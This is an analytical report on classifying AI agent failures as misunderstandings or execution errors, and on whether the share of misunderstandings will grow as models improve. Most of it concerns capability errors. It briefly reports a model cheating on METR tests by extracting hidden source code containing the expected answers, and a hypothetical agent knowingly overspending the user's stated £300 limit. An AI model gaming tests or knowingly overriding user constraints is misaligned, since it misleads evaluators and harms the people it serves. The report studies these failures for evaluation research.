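# Whether misunderstanding will dominate agent failures as execution skill improves

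## What separates a misunderstanding from an execution error?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. After receiving an instruction, it writes out some reasoning, takes an action such as running a command or querying a booking system, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes or something stops it. When a run fails, the outcome alone often doesn't show why. An agent that books the wrong flight may have used the booking system incorrectly, or it may have been trying from the start to book a flight the user didn't want. The difference matters for the common forecast that, as agents get better at using tools and completing long tasks, a growing share of their remaining failures will come from pursuing the wrong task. Testing that forecast requires classifying failures, and published schemes classify them differently.

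A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers), turns that text into actions. It runs the model's tool calls, which are requests that give a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, and controls what the model sees next. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in order. *BenchTrace* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reflect on past runs, divides a trajectory into steps, each made up of one action and the resulting observation.

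Long trajectories can exceed a model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at one time. When a run nears this limit, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of the run with a summary. If the summary leaves out a detail from the user's first message, the agent continues without it unless the harness provides a way to look up the original.

### What the specification contains

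The specification of a task is everything that determines what counts as doing it correctly, and the written prompt is only part of it. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for giving agents a growing library of learned skills, gives an example in which a user asks an in-car assistant to close all the windows and turn on the front defroster. The car's policy adds unstated conditions: the fan must go up to level 2, the air must point at the windshield, and the air conditioning must be on. The experimenters had deliberately removed the fan-speed tool. The baseline agent skipped that step and reported that the defroster was active, which matched the user's wording but broke the policy. In another case, the user asks for "the headlights" in low light without saying which beams. The baseline agent immediately switched on the low beams, while the agent with the skill library first checked the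 state of the exterior lights.

Software tasks can also depend on requirements that the agent hasn't been told. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark of 1,865 programming problems taken from real code repositories. Each problem comes with a statement of the issue, a list of requirements, and where relevant an interface naming the functions and classes that the tests expect. When they withheld the requirements and the interface, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%, although the models were just as skilled in both conditions. Not all of this drop is misunderstanding, because, as Deng and colleagues point out, the tests accept only a narrow set of solutions and can reject valid work when the extra detail is missing. If a solution fails only because it names a function differently, and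 the user would have been happy with that name, the model hasn't misunderstood the user.

Specifications also contain constraints, which are conditions the agent must respect while it pursues the goal, such as a budget, a company policy, or a ban on touching certain files. Many of the hard cases involve constraints.

### One instruction, five failures

A failure is an execution error if perfectly carrying out the agent's own reading of the task would have produced the right result, and a misunderstanding if it would not have. The agent's reading is the version of the task that best fits its written reasoning and its actions.

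On this test, execution errors include clumsy tool use, a poor plan for a correctly understood task, a bug in the code, and a wrong belief about how a program works. *BenchTrace* draws a different division, between strategy failures (flawed planning or decisions) and operation failures (incorrect low-level actions). A strategy failure can still be an execution error, because an agent can plan badly for the task the user meant.

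In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to move their London to Lisbon flight from Friday to Saturday, pay no more than £300 in total, and keep their checked bag. The Friday flight leaves from Gatwick, where the user's car is parked, but the user doesn't think to mention this.

Suppose first that the agent finds a suitable flight but sends the date in a format the booking system rejects. It tries the same call several more times and gives up. If it had executed its plan perfectly, it would have made the right booking, so this is an execution error.

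An agent might book a Saturday flight from Luton, on the other side of London, because the user specified only "London". Every tool call works, but the agent has filled a gap in the specification wrongly when it could have checked the existing booking or asked. This is a misunderstanding even if the user is partly to blame for the vague instruction, because the test is where the agent's task departed from the user's, not who was at fault.

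An agent can also misunderstand an explicit instruction. It might take the £300 limit to apply only to the fare, find a £280 fare, add the bag for £45 and book a trip that costs £325.

The fourth failure is harder to classify. The agent notes at the start that the fare must include the bag, and it filters its first searches accordingly. Forty steps later, after sold-out flights and a round of compaction, it books a fare that allows only hand luggage. The separating test gives different answers depending on when we assess the agent's understanding of the task. At first the agent understood the task, and executing it perfectly would have kept the bag, so the failure is an execution error. By the time it booked, the agent was working on a task that no longer included the bag, and it executed that task perfectly, so the failure is a misunderstanding. Both answers are defensible, so failures in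 which the agent first respects a constraint and later drops it should be counted separately, as lost constraints. Readers can then add them to either category and see how much the totals change.

Finally, the agent writes in its reasoning that the last Saturday seat costs £340, that this exceeds the user's limit, and that it will book the seat anyway. This is a disregarded constraint, because the agent can state the limit correctly and still breaks it. Neither better comprehension nor better skill would have helped, although a literal-minded reader could call it an execution error because the agent understood the task and failed to carry it out. But if the agent believed that the user would rather pay £40 extra than miss Saturday, it misjudged how firm the limit was, and the case is closer to a misunderstanding. A trajectory doesn't always contain enough evidence to tell which happened.

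### How published schemes would sort them

Researchers built their taxonomies mostly for debugging, and none of them for this test. The closest fits below come from applying their definitions to the flight.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems in which several language-model agents divide a job among themselves. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: specification issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. The first group mixes misunderstandings with other failures. It includes both "disobey task specification" and "loss of conversation history", so the misread limit, the forgotten bag and the deliberate overspend could all fall into it. The wrong airport, the only case where the instruction left something out, fits best under "fail to ask for clarification", which belongs to inter-agent misalignment.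 MAST has no separate mode for a malformed tool call.

One of their examples shows that a label like "disobey task specification" can leave the cause of a failure unclear. A team of agents was asked to write a version of the word game Wordle with a new word each day, and built it around a fixed word list. When the prompt explicitly ruled out a fixed list, the agents used one again. The first time, they filled a gap in the prompt wrongly. The second time, they broke an explicit condition, and we can't tell from the finished program whether they misread it, dropped it or ignored it.

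*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies the failures of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One type is "specification neglect", in which the agent "ignores or forgets an explicitly stated requirement". This would cover both the forgotten bag and the deliberate overspend. The wrong airport would count as a "false premise", an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. The paper groups both types under "epistemic" errors, where the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. It separates these from "competence" errors, where the agent lacked the knowledge or the ability.

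Not every error that Zhao and colleagues call "epistemic" is a misunderstanding. In one of their cases, Google's Gemini was asked to create a shared directory at a particular location. It tried a command that begins with "sudo" (which runs a command with administrator rights) and was told that no such program existed. It concluded that it lacked permission to write there, and eventually built the directory somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues reasonably classify this as a false premise. But the agent had started by stating the requested location correctly. It understood the task and was wrong about the machine, which makes this an execution error by the separating test. Anyone counting misunderstandings with this scheme has to divide "false premise" into assumptions about the task and assumptions about the environment, because the published category doesn't separate them.

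*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng et al.) blurs misunderstanding and execution error in its "wrong solution" category, which covers syntactically valid patches that are incorrect, incomplete or beside the point. An agent that misread the issue gets this label, and so does one that understood the issue and wrote a bug. The "incorrect file" category separates the two more clearly, since by definition the agent understood the high-level goal but looked in the wrong place. The appendix also describes a category for agents that misinterpret the objective altogether and act coherently on that flawed understanding, which is nearly the definition of misunderstanding used here. But because that category requires the agent to misinterpret the objective "altogether", an agent that gets the overall goal right and one condition wrong, like the agent with the £300 limit, would most likely be labelled "wrong solution".

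Two schemes use finer categories. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misidentifying the problem, not complying with instructions, failing to retain context, deviating from the goal and producing badly formatted output. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "instruction unfollowing" for departures from the instructions, "context miss" for overlooking something in the history, and "invocation issue" for botched tool calls.

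| Failure | Class by the separating test | Cemri and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Deshpande and colleagues | Bi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | Execution error | No mode | Knowledge gap or capability limitation | Tool-use | Formatting error | Invocation issue |
| Wrong airport | Misunderstanding | Fail to ask for clarification | False premise | Wrong solution | Incorrect problem identification | Insufficient context |
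| Misread price limit | Misunderstanding | Disobey task specification | Specification neglect or false premise | Wrong solution | Incorrect problem identification or instruction non-compliance | Instruction unfollowing |
| Forgotten bag | Lost constraint | Loss of conversation history | Specification neglect | Wrong solution | Context handling failure | Context miss |
| Deliberate overspend | Disregarded constraint | Disobey task specification or reasoning-action mismatch | Specification neglect | Wrong solution | Instruction non-compliance | Instruction unfollowing |

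Assigning a failure to a finer category requires a stronger claim about its cause. In one *TRAIL* example, the system instructions tell the agent to print no more than 500 characters, but it prints an entire output. The annotation labels this a context handling failure, meaning that the agent failed to retain the instruction. The only evidence attached is the line of code that printed everything, which fits equally well with an agent that retained the limit but ignored it.

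Some researchers sort failures by the ability the agent lacked rather than by cause in this sense. *TRACE*, a taxonomy by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues that shares its name with the skill-library method, uses abilities such as state-tracking and policy adherence. This helps in deciding what to train next, but it reveals little about misunderstanding, because an agent with poor policy adherence may have misread the £300 limit or overridden it.

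### How a failure gets its label

Most of these categories require a judgment about a trajectory, made by human annotators, language models or both. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft a label with supporting evidence for each of 1,184 failed runs. Two people then reviewed each full trajectory, checked the evidence and chose the final label.

Researchers usually report how well annotators agree as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

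κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. If two people agree on 90% of runs and chance alone would give 40%, kappa is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. Zhao and colleagues report 0.83 for root causes, and Cemri and colleagues report 0.88 among their human annotators. These high scores show that people applied the categories consistently, but not that the categories are the right ones. Two annotators can agree that a run is "specification neglect" without settling whether the agent forgot the requirement or overrode it. A shared machine-written draft may also bias both annotators towards the same answer.

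Misunderstandings are also harder to identify than other failures because the annotator needs to know what the user wanted. Zhao and colleagues tested a language model as a live monitor, using the first part of a trajectory to judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. It caught 3% of the failures that came from ignored requirements when given only the task's name, and 22% when also given the core requirements. The same information made little difference for failures that came from the environment (38% against 42%), because those show up in the agent's behavior. Even the better-informed monitor would miss the mistake of the agent that books from Luton, since the written instruction doesn't mention Gatwick. Datasets that record only the prompt and the trajectory will probably undercount such failures.

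Language models that grade runs or sort failures, known as LLM judges, make it practical to label thousands of trajectories, but how far to trust them is less clear. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5 the last 20 turns of each failed run and had it write a paragraph of reasoning and choose exactly one label. To support the method, they cite an 87% match between automated and human labels from earlier work by Yang and colleagues on the SWE-agent harness. Cemri and colleagues report a respectable kappa of 0.77 for their LLM annotator. Bi and colleagues got far worse results, with plain LLM judges naming the correct failure type in only 18–21% of runs and their own more structured method doing so in 42–46%. The tasks differed, however. Bi and colleagues had planted a single decisive failure in each of 303 otherwise successful runs and asked for its type from a list of ten. They were also presenting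 a rival method, so the plain judge was the baseline to beat.

*TRAIL* gives a more specific reason to be cautious about LLM judges. Deshpande and colleagues scored models on each error category using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real errors a judge finds with the share of its findings that are real. On context handling failures, nearly every model scored 0.00, and the best scored 0.18. This category includes lost constraints, so LLM judges may be weakest at detecting the failures that could determine whether misunderstandings or execution errors are counted as more common.

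Even a flawless judge would face the problem that failures come in chains. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators found 5.68 errors per trajectory on average, and Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one. Suppose the flight agent's malformed call comes first. The agent retries it thirty times before hitting on the right date format, the retries fill the context window, compaction drops the bag, and the agent books a fare without one. A scheme with one label per failure needs a rule for choosing among these events, and the rules differ:

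- The Who&When dataset, as Bi and colleagues describe it, generally marks the first mistake, here the malformed call.
- *Aegis* (2025) takes the first unsuccessful subtask and passes over errors that the agent corrects itself with no effect on the outcome. Whether the retries had an effect is open to argument.
- *Complete Cyclic Subtask Graphs for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes the earliest dominant cause that prevents completion, with an "unresolved" label for runs whose causes nobody can reliably pull apart.
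- Zhao and colleagues, like Bi and colleagues, look for the decisive error, the one that best accounts for the failure in hindsight. Here that is probably the loss of the bag.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure, arguing that causes interact. This keeps the chain of causes visible, but the shares no longer add up to 100%, and readers can't simply read off which cause is the largest.

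A judge's label also depends on which part of the trajectory it sees. Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5 tried to move into a code repository at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a website in the wrong directory. The first visible sign of the error came at step 23. Across their failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7 and the median run lasted 27 steps. A judge that reads only the last 20 turns, as in *SWE-Bench Pro*, could easily miss the origin of a failure like this and label its consequences instead.

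The choice of rule also affects how well a label predicts which improvements would prevent a failure. Under the decisive-error rule, the failure in the flight chain would count as a lost constraint. But better tool use would probably have prevented it. If the agent had got the date format right the first time, it would never have filled its context window and would probably have kept the bag on the booking.

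## Why might better execution leave misunderstanding as the main cause of failure?

An agent that never makes an execution error will still fail if it is working on the wrong task. The forecast starts from that observation and adds a claim about speed. It has three premises:

1. An agent that fails has either misunderstood the task or made an execution error.
2. As agents improve, execution errors ruin a smaller fraction of tasks.
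3. The fraction of tasks that misunderstandings ruin shrinks more slowly, or doesn't shrink at all.

If all three premises hold, misunderstandings will make up a growing share of failures, and eventually the majority if the trend continues long enough. The first premise is a simplification, because failures in which an agent loses or disregards a constraint don't fit neatly into either category.

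Misunderstanding can cause a larger share of failures even if the number of misunderstandings stays the same. An agent might fail 425 of every 1,000 tasks today, 50 of them through misunderstanding, and 96 next year, again with 50 through misunderstanding. The share would rise from about an eighth to about half, but the agent would misunderstand users just as often. The number would rise only if users delegated more tasks, or tasks with more details to misread.

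### Who makes the argument

The closest published statement of this idea is in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Surge AI. The study gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated shop for computer parts and sorted the failures into five levels, with tool use at the bottom and common-sense reasoning at the top. Weaker models failed mostly at the bottom, while stronger ones "primarily fail on tasks requiring contextual inference beyond explicit instructions". In one case, a customer asked about graphics cards and added that the name under her account should be set to Sarah Kim. GPT-5 tried to change the name on the account, but she was only identifying herself.

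That is clearly a misunderstanding, but some failures at the top level are not. When asked to find customers who were gamers, GPT-5 understood the task but planned it clumsily, searching a month of orders one day at a time. Ritchie and colleagues also leave counting the failures at each level to future work, so they offer an observation about strong models but not the shares of failures that the forecast is about.

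In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025), Zeng, Li and colleagues asked agents to build whole software projects from a requirements document, then traced 1,000 unimplemented requirements to their causes. The agents had overlooked 27.9% of them at the planning stage and misread or oversimplified another 22.2%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that "the core bottleneck is comprehension". But a further 21% failed only because some earlier feature didn't work, and they suspect that a few hard technical problems caused many of those failures. The sample also comes from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it can't show whether the share caused by misunderstanding grows as models improve.

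Some versions of the argument go beyond the evidence cited for them. Wang, Yang and colleagues write in a position paper, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, that studies increasingly find failures "in misunderstanding user intent" rather than in producing code that runs. They cite two studies, from 2022 and 2023, that were done before the current kind of coding agent existed. Their conclusion also extends well beyond misunderstanding, to whether people can check, steer and trust what an agent does.

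*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared failures described in research papers with failures recorded on GitHub, where developers share code and report problems. Errors in carrying out actions (calling tools, running code, handling files) accounted for 65.5% of the GitHub records and 17.4% of those from the literature. Developers are presumably more likely to report broken software than an agent that took them too literally, so the GitHub figure may overstate execution errors. Still, it is evidence against the idea that execution is nearly a solved problem.

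### The arithmetic

Suppose an agent misunderstands a task with probability M, and each of the task's n steps carries a probability p of an execution error that ruins the run. The agent succeeds only if it understands the task and gets through every step, so:

failure rate = 1 − (1 − M)(1 − p)^n

If we count every misunderstood task as a misunderstanding, even when the execution went wrong too, the share of failures due to misunderstanding is:

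share = M / [1 − (1 − M)(1 − p)^n]

The table starts with M at 5%, p at 1% and a task of 50 steps. These values are illustrative, not measurements.

| Case | M | p | n | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Misunderstandings per 1,000 tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 1% | 50 | 425 | 50 | 12% |
| Execution improves tenfold | 5% | 0.1% | 50 | 96 | 50 | 52% |
| Tasks also become ten times longer | 5% | 0.1% | 500 | 424 | 50 | 12% |
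| Longer tasks carry twice the constraints | 9.75% | 0.1% | 500 | 453 | 98 | 22% |
| Longer tasks carry ten times the constraints | 40% | 0.1% | 500 | 637 | 401 | 63% |

In the second row, which illustrates the forecast, execution gets ten times better while understanding stays the same, and misunderstanding goes from a minor cause of failure to the main one. In the third row, users respond to the better agent by giving it tasks ten times as long, and misunderstanding's share of failures falls back to its original level. So the second premise requires the error rate per step to fall faster than tasks lengthen.

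Suppose an agent has probability M of misunderstanding a task, and probability p of making a ruinous error at each of the task's n steps. If it understands the task, the chance that execution errors ruin it is E = 1 − (1 − p)^n. Misunderstandings cause most failures when M is larger than (1 − M)E, or equivalently when E is smaller than M / (1 − M). If M is 5%, E has to be below about 5.3%, so the agent must complete roughly 95% of the tasks it understands before misunderstanding becomes its main problem. That requires a per-step error rate below about 0.11% on a 50-step task and about 0.011% on a 500-step task.

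Short tasks meet this condition much more easily. Ritchie and colleagues cite a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. At ten steps, with M still at 5%, misunderstanding's share of failures is 36% when p is 1% and 84% when p is 0.1%. The person who intervenes may also catch some misunderstandings, which would lower M. Even so, if the forecast comes true, it will probably do so first in brief, closely supervised work rather than in week-long projects.

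The counting rule matters when misunderstanding's share of failures is close to half. In the second row, some misunderstood tasks would have failed on execution anyway. Counting those as execution failures lowers the share from 52% to 49%, so misunderstanding no longer accounts for most failures, even though the agent did nothing differently.

### Longer tasks with more to misread

The first three rows hold M fixed, which is hard to believe when tasks grow tenfold. Moving one flight involves a date, a price limit and a bag, while planning two weeks of travel for six people involves dozens of constraints. If the agent has the same small, independent chance m of misreading each of c constraints, its chance of misreading at least one is M = 1 − (1 − m)^c.

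*HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is built around this kind of accumulation. It takes programming and database tasks and removes or obscures an average of 3.8 pieces of critical information in each. An agent can pass only by resolving every gap. An agent that handled each of four gaps correctly 90% of the time would get all four right in only 66% of tasks.

Many gaps also stay hidden until the work is under way. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of a database task and a way to ask questions, it uncovered 11% of the gaps without access to the database and 61% with access. Longer work could therefore plausibly turn up more places to go wrong, but Trinh and colleagues planted these gaps, so the results don't show how many an ordinary task contains.

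The last two rows of the table show how adding constraints changes the share when a task is ten times as long. With twice as many constraints, execution errors are still well ahead. With ten times as many, misunderstandings cause 63% of failures, and this time their number rises too, from 50 to about 400 per thousand tasks. The 63% depends on the counting rule, because many runs at this length go wrong in both ways and the rule counts all of them as misunderstandings. Counting them as execution errors instead gives 38%. When constraints and steps grow in proportion, length has little effect on the comparison, which depends mainly on whether the agent is more likely to misread something or to make an execution error over the same stretch of work.

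### Where the formula breaks down

The execution half of the formula is a standard one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to work out the longest task a model can finish with a success rate s. In the notation above, that length is:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At a 0.1% error rate, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. Raising accuracy per step by less than one percentage point therefore lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long, which is why progress can look slow on short tests and fast on long ones.

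Sinha and colleagues assume that each step has the same chance of error regardless of what came before, and that the agent never corrects itself. They say neither assumption holds in practice. In their experiments, accuracy per step fell as a run went on, partly because models without a reasoning phase make more errors when their context contains earlier errors. A rising error rate makes long tasks fail on execution more often than the formula predicts, which lowers the share of failures caused by misunderstanding.

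Self-correction raises an agent's chance of success. Most of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined had recovered from at least one error, so p must be the chance of an error the agent doesn't recover from, which can be far lower than the rate at which it makes errors.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It cites Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business over a very long period. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. If execution errors cluster in a few disastrous runs, they ruin fewer tasks than the same number of errors spread evenly would. That also favours misunderstanding as the leading cause of failure, because the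 remaining runs contain few execution errors.

The formula also treats understanding and execution as unrelated, but a vague, sprawling task is probably harder both to understand and to execute. Better execution also keeps runs short, which can prevent lost constraints like the forgotten bag. If those count as misunderstandings, M could fall along with p even if the agent is no better at understanding what people want.

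### How fast has execution improved?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 finding that the horizon was doubling every seven months. A later forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates from the 2026 data that the horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024, but forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

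*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed tasks that take a person about four minutes. GPT-5 reached three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached twelve hours in February 2026. If we use human working time as a stand-in for the number of steps, this fourfold increase in task length over six months means the error rate per step fell to a quarter.

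This is good evidence for the second premise in particular, because METR's tasks leave little room for misunderstanding. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as "self-contained and well-specified", so that they are fair to both people and models, and notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. In the formula, METR holds M close to zero and measures the fall in p.

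However, the recent values are very uncertain. The twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) enlarged its task set to 228 in January. Of the 31 tasks that were eight hours or longer, it had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a range of 11.3 to more than 270 hours for the model, depending on how METR treats the cheating. METR counts strategies that the task forbids as cheating, and some of those may be disregarded constraints, which neither p nor M covers.

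METR's latest results suggest that the gains are uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updates METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that needed judgment. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A model can know exactly what METR wants and still be unable to produce it, so a useless design doesn't necessarily show misunderstanding. Weak judgment therefore shouldn't automatically count as evidence for the forecast that misunderstanding will dominate.

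Misunderstanding's share of failures depends as much on the length of the tasks people actually assign as on p, and none of this measures that length. With M at 5%, the formula makes misunderstanding the main cause of failure only on tasks shorter than about a thirteenth of the agent's 50% horizon. If that horizon is twelve hours, those are tasks that would take a person less than an hour. If users always assign tasks on which execution succeeds half the time, the share stays at about 10% however good agents get. If they choose tasks on which execution succeeds 80% of the time, it stays at about 21%, and it passes half only if they require a success rate of about 95%.

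Some evidence suggests that progress on real work is slower than METR's curve. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real research tasks its models complete at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from the curve predict. Misunderstanding could explain part of such a gap. An agent that misunderstood 15% of tasks would have an 80% horizon only about a quarter as long as its execution alone would allow. But a constant rate of misunderstanding would lower the curve without slowing its growth, so misunderstanding could explain the slower growth only if longer tasks were also easier to misread. Messy work could just as well slow growth by causing more execution errors.

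### Will misunderstandings become rarer too?

The third premise is the least secure, because M covers failures that have little in common. Some of the information an agent needs is information it can't look up, such as the fact that the user's car is parked at Gatwick, and better execution doesn't help in those cases.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found the same divide in instructions for managing servers and deployments. Agents mostly acted on the wrong resource, or on too many, when the instruction didn't specify which resource. Vague wording about what to do was less of a problem, because agents could recover the meaning as long as only one resource fitted. Agents also barely adjusted to how much damage a wrong guess could do.

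Training may keep M high as well. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that succeed, and Newsroom America notes that this is easier in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Tasks that software can check are usually fully specified. Trinh and colleagues criticize benchmarks for supplying complete instructions and rewarding "confident autonomy". An agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same as one that asked about it. If developers choose models based on such tests, they select strongly for a better p and only weakly for a lower M.

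However, agents can discover much of what users leave unsaid. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests agents on unstated requirements that they could find by inspecting their environment. In one example, a user asks for fewer distractions while reading, on a phone that is playing background sounds. Agents turned the sounds off and didn't turn them back on afterwards, although the user had chosen them and had asked for help only "while I read". An agent that first checked the existing settings and noticed that the request was temporary would have got this right. Checking settings is an ordinary part of tool use, and there's no obvious reason for it to improve more slowly than the rest.

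Suppose 4 of the 5 percentage points of M come from gaps like this, which an agent could fill by looking or reasoning, and 1 point comes from information it can't reach. If those 4 points fall tenfold along with p, M drops to 1.4%, and misunderstanding causes about 23% of failures on the 50-step task instead of 52%. The forecast then fails, even though execution has improved as much as in the second row of the table. The remaining 1 point would need a different remedy, such as asking the user, and Trinh and colleagues report that training can improve asking as well. Ritchie and colleagues leave open whether developers can train common sense directly or it comes with larger and more varied training.

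### Brooks on software, Norman and Reason on human error

The forecast resembles a well-known earlier argument about software engineering. Fred Brooks's 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet" separated the essential difficulty of software, working out what it should do and how its parts fit together, from the accidental difficulty of expressing this in code. Brooks thought deciding precisely what to build was the hardest single part of building software. *The Specification Trap* (2026), a blog post by the vendor NameOcean, applies this argument to coding agents and says the bottleneck "was never writing code".

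Brooks also used the same kind of arithmetic. If accidental work is less than nine-tenths of total effort, removing all of it can't make programmers ten times as productive, because the essential work remains. Similarly, an agent with perfect execution still fails at rate M. But Brooks was dividing up effort, not failures, and a part of the job that takes most of the time needn't cause most of the failures. He also counted design as essential, whereas the separating test classes a bad design for a correctly understood program as an execution error.

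Brooks also thought that clients usually don't know exactly what they want until they have seen a working version, so he recommended building prototypes. If he was right, an agent couldn't fill some gaps in a specification by asking questions, because the user doesn't have the answers yet. Early drafts that the user can react to would help more. On longer tasks, the agent has more time to build on a wrong guess before anyone reacts.

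Research on human error suggests that people's errors shift towards execution as their skill grows, the opposite of the forecast for agents. Donald Norman, in *The Design of Everyday Things*, and James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), both distinguish slips, where someone intends the right action but does another, from mistakes, where the intention or the plan is itself wrong. Norman observes that slips are more common among skilled people than among beginners. Experts do practised things with little attention, so they might, for example, pour coffee into the sugar bowl, while beginners are still working out what to do.

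The categories don't match exactly. Norman's mistakes include poor plans for the right goal, which count here as execution errors, so mistakes could become rarer without any drop in misunderstandings. Reason treats memory lapses as failures of execution, which would include the forgotten bag, and he separates deliberate rule violations from errors.

Agents also may not follow the human pattern. People make slips because practice lets them stop paying attention, and nobody has shown that training a language model has the same effect. Still, the comparison weakens the idea that greater skill must leave misunderstanding as the main cause of failure. Human experts have usually learned what clients tend to want while learning to do the work, so they get better at both. Agents, however, have so far learned mostly on tasks where somebody else had already decided what was wanted.

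## Do stronger models fail more by misunderstanding?

If the forecast is right, execution errors should make up a smaller share of failures in stronger models than in weaker ones on the same tasks, and misunderstandings should make up a larger share. Breakdowns published by several research groups mostly support the first prediction, since stronger models send fewer malformed commands and get stuck less often, with one large exception among coding agents. Support for the second prediction is much weaker. The kinds of failure that make up a larger share in stronger models often have no established cause, and where researchers have looked for one, many turn out to be execution errors.

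### Stronger models make fewer mechanical errors

The clearest difference comes from office work. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,600 tasks in seven languages, such as checking a delivery note against a stock ledger and leaving a note about the missing item. The models had to issue one action at a time in a fixed format, within 30 steps per task. A run succeeded only if it passed every check on the requested output and left all other existing files unchanged. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 49.2% of tasks and EuroLLM-9B, a small open model, on 10.8%.

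Gemini averaged 0.4 malformed actions per task and hit the step limit on 10% of tasks, while EuroLLM averaged 5.1 and hit the limit on 58%. The weaker models were mostly stuck, and more steps would hardly have helped them. When Ranaldi and colleagues raised the limit to 50 steps for six of the models, success rates rose by only 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points.

Ritchie and colleagues found examples of such errors in customer-support tasks. When asked for gold or platinum customers with high-priority support tickets, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro searched for tickets from a customer whose ID was "gold". GPT-4o found the right customers but entered "high" as the ticket's status instead of its priority. Somewhat better models used the tools correctly but couldn't adapt when something unexpected happened. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database listed as "VortexLabs".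 Three models searched for the name with the space, found nothing, and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the empty result as odd and searched by product name instead.

The exception is the breakdown of coding failures by Deng and colleagues, in which the best-scoring model failed mostly through incorrect tool use. The shares below come from the counts in their table, because the percentages in their text don't match it. The table leaves out a few small categories, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

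| Model | Tasks solved | Failures labelled | Tool use | Syntax error | Context overflow or loop | Wrong solution | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 541 | 70% | 8% | 3% | 11% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 689 | 18% | 23% | 8% | 37% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 533 | 5% | 3% | 51% | 11% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 712 | 39% | 30% | 8% | 19% | 1% |
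| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 789 | 28% | 26% | 0% | 33% | 4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 643 | 42% | 23% | 11% | 12% | 1% |

No column rises or falls steadily with the score. The two strongest models differ more from each other than from some of the weakest. Deng and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.1 is technically strong but has trouble with comprehension and algorithms, although nearly a quarter of its failures were syntax errors.

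Some misunderstandings could be labeled as "wrong solution", missed edge cases or the catch-all "other". But even if every failure with those labels was a misunderstanding, adding the instruction-following failures brings the total to only 17% for GPT-5, compared with 47% for Opus 4.1 and 38% for the much weaker GPT-4o.

These figures can't show how often the models misunderstand an ordinary request. Deng and colleagues deliberately removed ambiguity from the tasks and supplied detailed requirements, so the agents had few gaps to fill wrongly.

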